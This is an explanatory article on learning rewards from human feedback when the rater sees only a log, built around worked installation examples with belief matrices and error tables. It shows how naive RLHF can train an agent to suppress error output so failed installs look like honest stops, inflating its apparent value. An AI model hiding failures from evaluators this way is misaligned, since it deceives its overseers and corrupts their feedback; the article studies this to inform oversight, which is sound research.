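# Modelling what a human believes about hidden agent behaviour when learning rewards from feedback

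## Learning a reward from a human who sees only part of what the agent did

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI agent when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare samples of what the agent did, a program fits a numerical reward to their choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all used this method or close variants of it. People often see only part of what happened in each sample, although the theory behind RLHF usually assumes that they see all of it. For example, a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up on an answer has usually not seen the web pages the model read before writing it.

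*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem through a small example. An agent working in a user's terminal has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The human who rates the agent reads only a log file. The agent can add `2> /dev/null` to the install command, which discards error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log contains one line about the driver and nothing about CUDA. An agent that installed the driver and stopped would leave the same log. The human's rating therefore depends on what they believe happened, and anyone who wants to learn the human's values from the rating needs some model of that belief.

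Evaluators have made this sort of mistake outside of toy examples. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes gave the hand good marks because they believed it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré distinguish this difficulty from cases where the human has the full record, such as a long mathematical proof, but lacks the skill to judge it. The installation case involves only the first difficulty, because the human could judge a failed installation if they saw it.

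### The installation task as a decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some **state**, the agent picks an **action**, and the two together determine the probabilities for the next state. In the CUDA task, the states are the start, "driver installed", "CUDA installed", "CUDA failed" and the end. "CUDA installed" and "CUDA failed" each have two versions, one for ordinary logging and one for suppressed errors. The agent can install the driver, install CUDA with ordinary logging, install CUDA with errors suppressed, or stop. The only random step is installing CUDA once the driver is in place, which succeeds with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1. Installing CUDA without the driver always fails.

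A **policy**, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. "Install the driver, then install CUDA with errors suppressed" is a policy. A **trajectory**, written ξ, is the full sequence of states the agent went through, whether or not anyone saw it. Here every trajectory has four states, s₀ to s₃, and an agent that finishes early waits in the end state. Lang and Forré also include actions in ξ, but they are unnecessary in the CUDA task because the state already records whether the agent suppressed the errors.

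The **reward** R attaches a number to each state, according to how much the human values being there. In the CUDA task R is 1 for the installed driver, 10 for an installed CUDA (by either command), −5 for a visible failure and −5 − r for a hidden one. The start and the end are worth 0. The quantity r, which is zero or positive, measures how much the human minds a concealed failure over and above the failure itself. The **return** G is the total value of a trajectory to the human:

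G(ξ) = R(s₀) + R(s₁) + R(s₂) + R(s₃)

A discount factor γ may shrink the later terms, but both examples used here set γ to 1. We write the step from rewards to returns as G = Γ(R), where Γ adds up the rewards along each trajectory. Lang and Forré point out that a human could value whole trajectories in ways that no such sum reproduces, and their version of the theory allows for this.

The **observation** o is the part or trace of the trajectory that the human sees, here the log. An **observation function** O maps each trajectory ξ to its log, o = O(ξ). This definition doesn't depend on what the agent sees, which is the state.

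With three steps available, the CUDA task has eight possible trajectories. The returns and logs below follow the worked example in Lang and colleagues' appendix.

| What the agent did | Return G | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at once | 0 | nothing |
| Tried CUDA without the driver, errors suppressed | −5 − r | nothing |
| Tried CUDA without the driver, ordinary logging | −5 | CUDA error |
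| Installed the driver, then stopped | 1 | driver success |
| Installed the driver; CUDA failed, errors suppressed | −4 − r | driver success |
| Installed the driver; CUDA failed, ordinary logging | −4 | driver success, CUDA error |
| Installed the driver; CUDA succeeded, errors suppressed | 11 | driver success, CUDA success |
| Installed the driver; CUDA succeeded, ordinary logging | 11 | driver success, CUDA success |

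Eight trajectories produce only five different logs. The last two rows share both a log and a return, so a human who confuses them still values the log correctly. Two other pairs share a log but have different returns, so the human can misvalue it. An empty log can mean that the agent did nothing or that it failed at the task without logging anything, and a log with only the driver line can come from a trajectory with a return of 1 or one with a return of −4 − r.

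What remains is to score policies. The **policy value** J(π) is the average return when the agent follows π, with each trajectory weighted by how often π produces it:

J(π) = Σ P(ξ | π) · G(ξ), summed over all trajectories ξ

Installing the driver and stopping has value 1. Installing the driver and then CUDA with ordinary logging gives 11 with probability p and −4 otherwise, for an expected value of 15p − 4. Suppressing the errors subtracts a further r whenever the installation fails, so its expected value is 15p − 4 − (1 − p)r, and it doesn't benefit the human at any p. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the three values are 1, 3.5 and 3. The human therefore wants the agent to attempt CUDA with ordinary logging when p is above 1/3, and to stop after the driver when p is below 1/3.

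### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The agent's trainers do not have the reward column of numbers. It exists, if anywhere, in the human's head, and the trainers have to recover it from choices. Suppose for now that the human does see whole trajectories. The standard model of their choices gives the probability that they prefer ξ to ξ′ as

P(ξ ≻ ξ′) = σ( β · (G(ξ) − G(ξ′)) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

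The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in return into a probability between 0 and 1. If two trajectories have equal return, the human picks each with probability 50%, and the wider the gap, the more likely they are to pick the better one. The positive number β sets how sharply that probability rises with the gap. The human almost never picks the worse trajectory when β is very large, and chooses almost at random when β is near zero. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and reward learning researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality.

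With β = 0.2 and r = 1, a human who sees everything prefers "driver, then stop" (return 1) to a visible CUDA failure (return −4) with probability σ(0.2 × 5) = σ(1), about 73%. They prefer a successful installation to stopping with probability σ(2), about 88%. They prefer a visible failure to a hidden one with probability σ(0.2), only about 55%, because the returns differ by just 1.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned this model into a practical training method. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and the formula above converted the summed rewards for the two clips into a predicted choice probability. Training adjusted the network to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a clear choice, this is minus the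 logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the clip the rater picked, so confident wrong predictions are penalised most. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points predicts how often one player beats another. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious, which the sigmoid alone does not account for.

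The model is still used, now with pairs of written responses instead of video clips, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry objective as the most common one for reward models. Its assumption that human choices follow a sigmoid exactly is a simplification, since real preferences can be cyclic and differ between raters, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

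### What unlimited comparisons determine when the human sees everything

Suppose the trainers could ask for as many comparisons as they liked. For each pair of trajectories, the share of choices going to ξ would settle down to the true probability P(ξ ≻ ξ′). The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so they can run it backwards:

G(ξ) − G(ξ′) = (1/β) · ln( P / (1 − P) ), with P short for P(ξ ≻ ξ′)

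In the example, a choice rate of 73.1% gives odds of 2.72 to 1. The logarithm of that is 1, and dividing by β = 0.2 gives the gap of 5 between stopping and a visible failure. By the same steps, a rate of 88.1% gives the gap of 10 between success and stopping. If the visible failure has an unknown return c, then stopping has a return of c + 5 and success has a return of c + 15. Every other trajectory's return can be written relative to c in the same way, so the comparisons determine the whole return function except for c.

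The missing number, c, does not affect which policy is chosen. Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to every J(π), because the probabilities of the trajectories under any policy sum to 1. At p = 0.5, the open installation has value c + 7.5 and stopping has value c + 5. The installation's value is higher by 2.5 whatever c is, which matches the difference between the true values of 3.5 and 1. Christiano and colleagues met the same indeterminacy in practice and handled it by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero.

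The reward function is harder to determine than the return. In the CUDA task, every trajectory visits the start once and then passes through three further states. Raising the start's reward by 3 and lowering every other state's reward by 1 therefore leaves all eight returns unchanged, and no comparison of trajectories could reveal the change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies all such undetectable changes for endless, discounted trajectories with rewards on the moves between states. The trivial kind changes the reward of moves that the agent can never reach. The other kind, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's, so if Φ is the same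 at all possible starting states, every return shifts by the same constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that these two kinds of change, alone or combined, are the only ones that sigmoid comparisons of complete trajectories fail to detect. Lang and colleagues use the part of this result that matters for choosing a policy, which is that the comparisons determine G up to a constant.

The result requires infinite data, and Skalse and colleagues stress that it relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also assumes that β is known. This is the least troubling of the three assumptions, because trainers who do not know β can still recover the product β · G up to a constant, and multiplying all returns by a positive number does not change the best policy.

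The shape of the noise matters more, because the trainers infer how far apart the trajectories' returns are from how often the human makes mistakes. A human who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the trajectories. Suppose the trainers know only that success beats stopping and stopping beats a visible failure. Returns of 11, 1 and −4 fit that order, and so do returns of 2, 1 and −4. Under the first set the agent should attempt CUDA whenever p exceeds 1/3, and under the second only when p exceeds 5/6. At p = 0.5, the agent should therefore attempt CUDA under the first set but not under the second.

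All of this depends on the human's choices responding to ξ. When the human sees only o, a choice rate near 50% does not necessarily mean that two trajectories are about equally good. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that, for comparisons in general, choices can be close to even despite a large difference because the evidence for it is hard to see. Under the standard model, such choices imply a small gap in reward. For example, a hidden CUDA failure and an honest stop after installing the driver differ in return by 5 + r, but the human sees identical logs.

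### A second task, where a missing line can mean success

Lang and colleagues pair the CUDA task, where the bad outcome can go unrecorded, with a second task where the good outcome can go unrecorded. The agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. With default settings, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a success leaves no trace. The agent can add a `--verbose` flag, which makes the installer print a long report. The human dislikes reading that report, and the penalty for it is r, which is now strictly positive. As before, p is the probability that the second installation succeeds once the first package is in place.

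The state rewards are 1 for Python, 5 for a quiet NumPy success, 5 − r for a verbose one and −1 for a failure.

| What the agent did | Return G | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at once | 0 | nothing |
| Tried NumPy without Python | −1 | NumPy error |
| Installed Python, then stopped | 1 | Python success |
| Installed Python; NumPy succeeded, default logging | 6 | Python success |
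| Installed Python; NumPy succeeded, verbose logging | 6 − r | Python success, long NumPy report |
| Installed Python; NumPy failed | 0 | Python success, NumPy error |

Stopping after Python and installing NumPy quietly are the only two trajectories here that share a log. Stopping after Python has a policy value of 1, the default installation 6p, and the verbose installation p(6 − r). The human wants the default installation whenever p is above 1/6, and the verbose installation is never the best choice.

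The human sees nearly the same log in both tasks, but the behaviour it may hide is bad in the first and good in the second. With r = 1, a log that ends after the driver line comes from a trajectory worth 1 if the agent honestly stopped, or −5 if it concealed a failure. A log that ends after the Python line comes from a trajectory worth 1 if the agent never tried, or 6 if it quietly succeeded. A human who assumes the worse case undervalues an agent that honestly stopped in the first task and one that succeeded in the second. A human who assumes the better case overvalues an agent that concealed a failure in the first and one that never tried in the second. The value the human gives a log depends on the probabilities they assign to the two possible trajectories, which Lang and colleagues collect in a belief matrix with one row for each log.

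## Writing down the human's belief and checking that it is consistent

Let b(ξ|o) be the probability the human assigns to trajectory ξ after reading log o. For three of the five CUDA logs, the human has to divide their belief between two trajectories that could have produced the log.

Let h be the probability the human gives to a hidden CUDA failure when the log shows only the driver. Lang and colleagues call h the human's suspicion. For simplicity, they use the same h for the empty log, where the alternative is that the agent did nothing. Let k be the probability the human gives to ordinary logging when the log shows a successful CUDA installation.

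The **belief matrix** B holds all these numbers. Its columns are the eight trajectories, in the order of the earlier table of returns.

| Log | ξ₁: stopped at once | ξ₂: no driver, hidden failure | ξ₃: no driver, visible failure | ξ₄: driver, then stopped | ξ₅: driver, hidden failure | ξ₆: driver, visible failure | ξ₇: success, errors suppressed | ξ₈: success, ordinary logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
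| nothing | 1 − h | h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| driver success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − h | h | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| driver success, CUDA error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| driver success, CUDA success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − k | k |

The **observation return** is the return the human expects given the log. Multiplying the matrix B by the list of returns G gives it for every log at once:

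(B·G)(o) = Σ b(ξ|o) · G(ξ), summed over all trajectories ξ

The log that shows only the driver has an observation return of (1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r), which simplifies to 1 − h(5 + r). With r = 1 and h = 1/3, this is −1. The empty log has an observation return of −h(5 + r). The two logs with an error message keep their true values of −5 and −4, and the log with a CUDA success keeps its value of 11 whatever k is.

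The human is uncertain in only one row of the NumPy matrix, the one for the log that ends after Python. If the human assigns probability d to a quiet success given that log, the log's observation return is (1 − d) · 1 + d · 6 = 1 + 5d.

Lang and Forré compute the observation return from the rewards by counting how often the human expects the agent to have visited each state. Given the driver-only log, the human expects one visit to the start, one to "driver installed", h visits to the hidden failure and 2 − h to the end state. Multiplying each count by its state's reward and summing gives 1 − h(5 + r) again. In matrix terms, the observation return is B·Γ applied to R. Two reward functions that give every trajectory the same return therefore also give every log the same observation return, a property Lang and Forré call faithfulness.

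### From the belief to a choice

The human now compares logs in the way that the standard model has them compare trajectories, with observation returns in place of true returns:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ( β · ((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)) )

If every trajectory had its own log and the human read each one correctly, B would be the identity matrix and this model would reduce to the standard one. In the CUDA task, the two models differ. With r = 1, h = 1/3 and β = 0.2 as before, consider a human comparing a driver-only log with one that shows the driver and a CUDA error. The observation returns are −1 and −4, so the human prefers the driver-only log with probability σ(0.6), about 65%, whether it came from an honest stop or a hidden failure. A human who saw everything would prefer an honest stop to the visible failure 73% of the time, and a hidden failure to the visible one 45% of the time.

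The rule assumes that the human averages over the possibilities and makes sigmoid-shaped errors. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do neither exactly. They regard the sigmoid assumption as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their model. The averaging assumption also affects what h means. Someone who thinks a hidden failure has a probability of 1/3, but judges every log by the worst thing that could lie behind it, will choose exactly like someone who averages with h = 1, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has a pessimistic belief or is cautious about risk.

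This choice rule is a special case of a more general one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, wanted a single way to learn rewards from many kinds of human behaviour, including demonstrations, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. They treat each as a choice from a set of options. The difficulty is that returns belong to trajectories, and an instruction or a press of the off-button is not a trajectory. They therefore add a **grounding function** ψ, which turns each option c into a probability distribution over trajectories. The human picks c with probability

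P(c) = exp(β · E[G(ξ)]) / (the sum of the same expression over all options)

where E[G(ξ)] is the average return when ξ follows the distribution ψ(c). With two options, this is the sigmoid rule.

In ordinary comparisons the options are already trajectories, so the grounding function leaves them unchanged. It maps pressing the off-button to the robot's path up to that moment, followed by standing still. Jeon and colleagues map a punishment to the trajectory the human expected, because people tend to reward and punish relative to their expectations. In Lang and colleagues' model the options are logs, and the belief b(·|o) is the grounding function.

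Someone still has to choose the grounding function, and a wrong choice leads to a wrong reward. Jeon and colleagues usually ground an instruction in a uniform distribution over all the trajectories that fit it. A learner that treated logs this way would set h to 1/2 in the CUDA task, however likely the installation was to succeed. But Bayes' rule implies that a human should be less suspicious when CUDA nearly always installs without trouble, because an agent that tried with errors suppressed would probably have left a success message.

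### Deriving the belief from a policy prior

A Bayesian human starts with a **policy prior** b(π), their probabilities for how the agent tends to behave before they see any log. They also know where the agent starts, how likely each action is to lead to each state, and which log lines each state produces. From these they can work out how likely each trajectory was in advance:

b(ξ) = Σ b(π) · P(ξ | π), summed over the policies the human considers possible

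Bayes' rule then gives the belief after reading the log:

b(ξ|o) = P(o | ξ) · b(ξ) / Σ P(o | ξ′) · b(ξ′), where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′

In both installation tasks, the trajectory determines the log, so P(o | ξ) is either 1 or 0. The human rules out every trajectory that would have produced a different log from the one observed, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

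Lang and colleagues show that the human can also do this one line at a time. They keep a weight for every pair of a policy π and a partial trajectory s₀, …, sₜ. When the next line oₜ₊₁ arrives, they update the weight for each possible next state:

new weight ∝ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) · [ Σₐ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a) · π(a | sₜ) ] · old weight

The term in brackets is the probability that this policy moves the agent from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, summed over the actions it might take. The factor in front is the probability that the new state produces the line the human has just read. At the end, the human sums the weights over policies to get the belief about the trajectory.

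For example, suppose the human considers six policies before reading the driver-only log. Each policy either installs or skips the driver, then handles CUDA in one of three ways. The first message reports a successful driver installation, which rules out the three policies that skip the driver. The remaining three install the driver and then stop (prior weight w_T), attempt CUDA with errors suppressed (w_H), or attempt CUDA with ordinary logging (w_C).

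| What the log shows | Stop after the driver | CUDA, errors suppressed | CUDA, ordinary logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| driver success | w_T | w_H | w_C |
| then no CUDA message | w_T | w_H(1 − p) | 0 |
| then nothing more | w_T | w_H(1 − p) | 0 |

An agent that stops never produces a CUDA message, so w_T stays as it is. An agent that suppresses errors stays silent only if the installation fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. Ordinary logging always leaves a message of one kind or the other, so its weight falls to zero. The odds of a hidden failure to an honest stop are therefore w_H(1 − p) to w_T, and

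h = w_H(1 − p) / (w_H(1 − p) + w_T)

With equal weights and p = 0.5, the odds are 1 to 2 and the suspicion h is 1/3. It falls to 1/11 when p is 0.9 and rises to 9/19, or about 47%, when p is 0.1. The suspicion does not depend on w_C, so a human who thinks the agent almost always uses ordinary logging has the same suspicion as one who thinks it almost never does, as long as they agree on p and on the ratio of w_H to w_T.

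The formula can also be used to work out what a human with a given h must believe. In their simulations, Lang and colleagues set h directly, to 0.5 when p is 0.5 and to 0.9 when p is 0.1. A Bayesian human would have these suspicions only if they thought hiding errors was twice as likely as stopping in the first case, and ten times as likely in the second.

In the NumPy task, the chance of success p has the opposite effect. A higher p makes the human read silence as success more often, whereas in the CUDA task it makes them suspect a failure less often. Default logging is silent when the installation succeeds, so the odds of a quiet success to an honest stop are w_D · p to w_T, where w_D is the prior weight on attempting NumPy with default logging. With equal weights and p = 0.5, d is 1/3 and the observation return is about 2.67.

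The same reasoning shows that using a single h for two rows of the CUDA matrix is a simplification. Without the driver, CUDA always fails, so an agent that tries it with errors suppressed always leaves an empty log. A human who gives that policy the same weight as stopping at once has a suspicion of 1/2, not 1/3, when they see an empty log. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the two suspicions could differ, but say that allowing for this would complicate the algebra without revealing any new kind of agent behaviour.

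Bayes' rule does not define the human's updated belief when they thought every trajectory that could produce the observed log was impossible. For example, someone who is certain that the agent always attempts CUDA with ordinary logging has w_T = w_H = 0, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero when they see a driver-only log. They will still form some belief, but their prior does not determine it.

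### Which results need a consistent belief

Few of the results about B need all of this. Lang and colleagues' main identifiability theorem describes what a learner that knows B and β can find out about G from unlimited comparisons of logs. It holds for any belief, rational or not, whose probabilities sum to one for each log. The learner inverts the sigmoid to get the differences between observation returns, and the rest is linear algebra on B that doesn't use Bayes' rule.

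The theorem therefore covers a human who always assumes the worst, with h = 1 at every p, and even one who takes a driver-only log as proof that CUDA installed successfully. But the learner may not be able to find out everything it needs from the second human, whose belief gives no weight to stopping after the driver under any log. The learner can work out the return of that trajectory only indirectly, if at all, from rewards the trajectory shares with others.

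| Condition | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Every row of B sums to one | The main identifiability theorem |
| No probability on trajectories that could not have produced the log | The entries of 0 and 1 in the installation matrices |
| Agreement with Bayes' rule and the true dynamics | The derivation from a policy prior, and Lang and colleagues' results on noisy logs and on known policies |
| A prior that matches the agent's real policy | The result on known policies only |
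| The same belief in every comparison | The choice rule, and with it the identifiability theorem |
| A learner that knows what the human saw | The identifiability theorem in its basic form |

**Rows that sum to one.** As with full trajectories, adding a constant to every return should not change any choice. This holds if each row of B sums to one, because the observation return then rises by the whole constant. Suppose someone fills in the driver-only row wrongly, with 1/3 for a hidden failure and 1/3 for stopping, so that it sums to 2/3. With r = 1 the observation return is −4/3, and the human prefers this log to a visible failure at −4. Adding 12 to every return raises the visible failure to 8 but the driver-only log only to 20/3, so the human's preference reverses. With the correct entries of 2/3 and 1/3, the log is 3 points ahead both before and after the change. It is also enough for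 the rows to have equal sums. If they all summed to 2, the effect on the choices would be the same as doubling β.

**No impossible trajectories.** In the installation examples, Lang and colleagues assume that b(ξ|o) is positive only when O(ξ) = o, so the human can be wrong only when two trajectories produce the same log. Suppose instead that the human sometimes misreads a success message, and assigns probability 0.2 to a visible failure when the log shows that CUDA installed. The observation return of that log falls from 11 to 0.8 · 11 + 0.2 · (−4) = 8, even though nothing was hidden. A learner that relied on the matrix above would value success at 8. If all the other returns were correct, it would attempt CUDA only when p exceeds 5/12, although the correct threshold is 1/3.

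The identifiability theorem still holds despite this mistake if the learner knows about it. The learner can take the value of a visible failure, −4, from the log that contains one, and solve 0.8x + 0.2 · (−4) = 8 to get x = 11.

**Bayes' rule and the true dynamics.** A human can apply Bayes' rule correctly while holding false beliefs about the environment. With equal weights on hiding and stopping, someone who believes that CUDA installs 90% of the time has a suspicion of 1/11, even if the real rate is 50%. Their row still sums to one, so the theorem applies. But a learner that calculates the human's suspicion from the real rate will wrongly get 1/3. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a similar mismatch in the learner's own belief about a hidden state, which the learner updates using a dynamics model estimated from data. The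 paper bounds how much errors in that model affect the belief and, through it, the estimated reward.

The calculations above don't require the human to be right about the agent. The human's policy prior has to match the agent's real policy only if we want the stronger guarantee that the human's average rating of the agent equals its true value.

**The same belief in every comparison.** The choice rule uses one fixed matrix, so the human must interpret a given log the same way every time. Lang and colleagues assume a single human whose internal state does not change, and note that beliefs can differ from person to person. Even a single, perfectly rational human can break this condition by learning about the agent from successive logs. Suppose they believe that every log comes from the same agent with the same fixed policy, that hiding and stopping are initially equally likely, and that p =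 0.5. Their suspicion is 1/3 after one driver-only log, 1/5 after a second and 1/9 after a third, because an agent that kept attempting CUDA would probably have succeeded by then. With r = 1, the observation return of the same log rises from −1 to −0.2 and then to about 0.33, so no single row of B describes all three judgments. To avoid this, the human would have to treat each log as coming from a fresh draw of the policy, including the two logs in a single comparison.

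A learner that has the trajectory and the observation function can compute the log the human saw, provided each trajectory always produces the same log. If logs are partly random, the learner has only choice rates averaged over the logs that the human might have read. Lang and colleagues give an example with two trajectories, a and b, worth −1 and 2, and a log that names the correct trajectory two-thirds of the time. A Bayesian human who starts out undecided believes the log with probability 2/3, so the observation returns are 0 for a log that names a and 1 for a log that names b. With β = 1, the human prefers the log that names b 73.1% of the time.

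The learner, however, sees the human choose b over a only 57.7% of the time, because the logs are sometimes swapped and sometimes identical. If it knows how often each happens, it can undo the averaging. Both logs are right with probability 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/9, and in the remaining 4/9 of cases they name the same trajectory and the human picks at random. Writing x for the choice rate between the two different logs, the learner has

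0.577 = (4/9) · x + (1/9) · (1 − x) + (4/9) · (1/2)

which gives x = 0.731 and a gap of 1 between the observation returns. Changing the log from a to b moves the human's belief by only 1/3, so the true returns must differ by 3. A learner that read the 57.7% as a direct comparison of a and b would put the difference at about 0.31.

The learner can recover the returns from the human's choices for any number of trajectories if there are as many possible logs as trajectories, the table giving the probability of each log under each trajectory is invertible, and the human is Bayesian with a prior that rules out no trajectory. It is not enough for each trajectory to produce the logs at different rates. Lang and colleagues give an example with three trajectories in which the third produces each log with the average of the first two trajectories' probabilities. Anyone who saw enough logs from one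 of these trajectories could tell which it was, but the learner still cannot determine the returns.

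## What ordinary training learns from this human

Ordinary RLHF does not account for what the rater saw. The trainers have the human's choices, and they have the full trajectories because their own software ran the agent. They fit returns to the choices with the standard model, as if the human had compared ξ with ξ′ directly. We call this **naive learning**.

In the CUDA task with r = 1, h = 1/3 and β = 0.2, the human prefers a driver-only log to one with a visible CUDA failure about 65% of the time. The naive learner inverts the sigmoid and infers that stopping after the driver is worth 3 more than a visible failure, although the true gap is 5. It also infers that a hidden failure is worth 3 more than a visible one, when it is worth 1 less.

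The same thing happens for every pair of trajectories. The human's real choice rate and the learner's model of it are

real: P(ξ ≻ ξ′) = σ( β · ((B·G)(O(ξ)) − (B·G)(O(ξ′))) )

assumed: P(ξ ≻ ξ′) = σ( β · (G̃(ξ) − G̃(ξ′)) )

where G̃ is the return function the learner is fitting. The two lines agree for all pairs only if G̃(ξ) equals (B·G)(O(ξ)) plus a constant. We write G_obs(ξ) for (B·G)(O(ξ)), the observation return of the log that ξ leaves behind. The trainers wanted G, and with unlimited data they get G_obs.

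Lang and Forré reach the same conclusion in their own framework. They add that weak-to-strong generalisation, where a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, starts from the same mismatch. Researchers who use it hope that the learner's built-in biases will steer it towards G anyway.

In the CUDA task, the following state rewards reproduce G_obs exactly: −2 for the start, 1 for the driver, 12 for a CUDA success, −3 for a visible failure, and 0 for both a hidden failure and the end. The agent therefore receives no penalty for a hidden failure, although the human would have given it −6.

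No set of state rewards can reproduce G_obs in the NumPy task. With d = 1/3, failing without Python looks 1 point worse than stopping at once, while failing after Python looks 2.67 points worse than stopping there. A single reward for the failure state can't produce both gaps. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can fit any function of the whole trajectory. A learner that scores states one by one could only approximate G_obs.

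Once the trainers have G_obs, they train the agent to maximise its average:

J_obs(π) = Σ P(ξ | π) · G_obs(ξ), summed over all trajectories ξ

Lang and colleagues show in Proposition 4.1 that, if observations are deterministic and comparisons unlimited, a policy is optimal for naive RLHF if it maximises J_obs. With p = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, suppressing the errors has an apparent value of 5 and a true value of 3, ordinary logging has an apparent and true value of 3.5, and stopping after the driver has an apparent value of −1 and a true value of 1. The agent therefore learns to suppress the errors, even though ordinary logging has the highest true value.

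J_obs would equal J if the human knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. Someone who knows that the agent always suppresses errors treats a driver-only log as proof of failure and values it at −5. Their average rating is then 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · (−5) = 3, which is correct. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general, including for random logs, because averaging a correct Bayesian posterior over the logs a policy produces recovers the policy's true trajectory probabilities. They call the assumption unrealistic. The human would need a different h for every policy the agent tried during training.

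### Why the logs have to be deterministic

When logs are partly random, the learner only has access to average choice rates. Applying the inverse sigmoid to an average choice rate does not give the average gap in observation return, so the derivation above no longer holds.

In the earlier example, where a log is correct two-thirds of the time about whether the trajectory was a or b, a looks worth 1/3 on average and b looks worth 2/3. The gap is 0.33, and the naive learner infers 0.31. The difference is small here, but with three or more trajectories, the inferred gap from a to b plus the gap from b to c may not equal the gap from a to c. No return function then fits all the choices.

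### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that adjusts a language model directly to fit people's choices between pairs of responses. It relies on a formula for the best policy when training rewards good responses but also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In the form given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), with α for the strength of the penalty, the formula is

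π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / α ) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π_ref is the model before training, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = α · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + α · ln Z(x)

When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the Z(x) terms cancel, so the predicted choice depends only on how much more or less likely each response has become. Training can fit those probabilities without computing a reward.

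The human's choices still determine the result. If two responses look the same to the human, DPO multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, even if the model looked up the facts for one and made them up for the other.

In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) give the corresponding result for tasks with many steps, with DPO as the single-step special case. Their method fits a Q-function, which gives the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state. For a fixed policy, the Q-function and the reward determine each other, so they can write the choice probabilities in terms of Q alone. They prove that the method converges to the optimal policy for the reward that best fits the choices, provided that the reinforcement learning algorithm converges and a regularisation term makes this reward unique.

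Lang and colleagues use this theorem to extend their analysis to both methods. When choices come from logs, the return implied by the best fit is again G_obs. However, DPO also penalises departures from the starting model, so its policy moves towards high apparent value without necessarily maximising it.

### Measuring how wrong the human is

Lang and colleagues split the human's mistake about a trajectory into two quantities, neither of which is ever negative:

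overestimation error: E⁺(ξ) = max(0, G_obs(ξ) − G(ξ))

underestimation error: E⁻(ξ) = max(0, G(ξ) − G_obs(ξ))

At least one of them is always zero. For the CUDA task they are as follows.

| What the agent did | G | G_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at once | 0 | −h(5 + r) | 0 | h(5 + r) |
| No driver, hidden failure | −5 − r | −h(5 + r) | (1 − h)(5 + r) | 0 |
| No driver, visible failure | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
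| Driver, then stopped | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) | 0 | h(5 + r) |
| Driver, hidden failure | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) | (1 − h)(5 + r) | 0 |
| Driver, visible failure | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA success, errors suppressed | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA success, ordinary logging | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

For a hidden failure after the driver, the human assigns probability 1 − h to the agent having honestly stopped, which would be worth 5 + r more than what happened. They assign probability h to what actually happened, which adds no error. The average overestimation error is therefore (1 − h)(5 + r).

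The zeros for a successful installation arise instead because both trajectories that could have produced that log are worth 11, so mistaking one for the other does not change the value.

In this table, suspicion only moves error from one trajectory to another, because the overestimate of a hidden failure and the underestimate of an honest stop always add up to 5 + r.

For a policy, Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of the two errors over the trajectories that π produces. With p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 1/3, the three policies that install the driver have these values:

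| After installing the driver | J | J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| CUDA, errors suppressed | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| CUDA, ordinary logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An agent can raise its apparent value by making the human overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each, both relative to a reference policy π_ref, which in their results is the policy that is truly best for the human.

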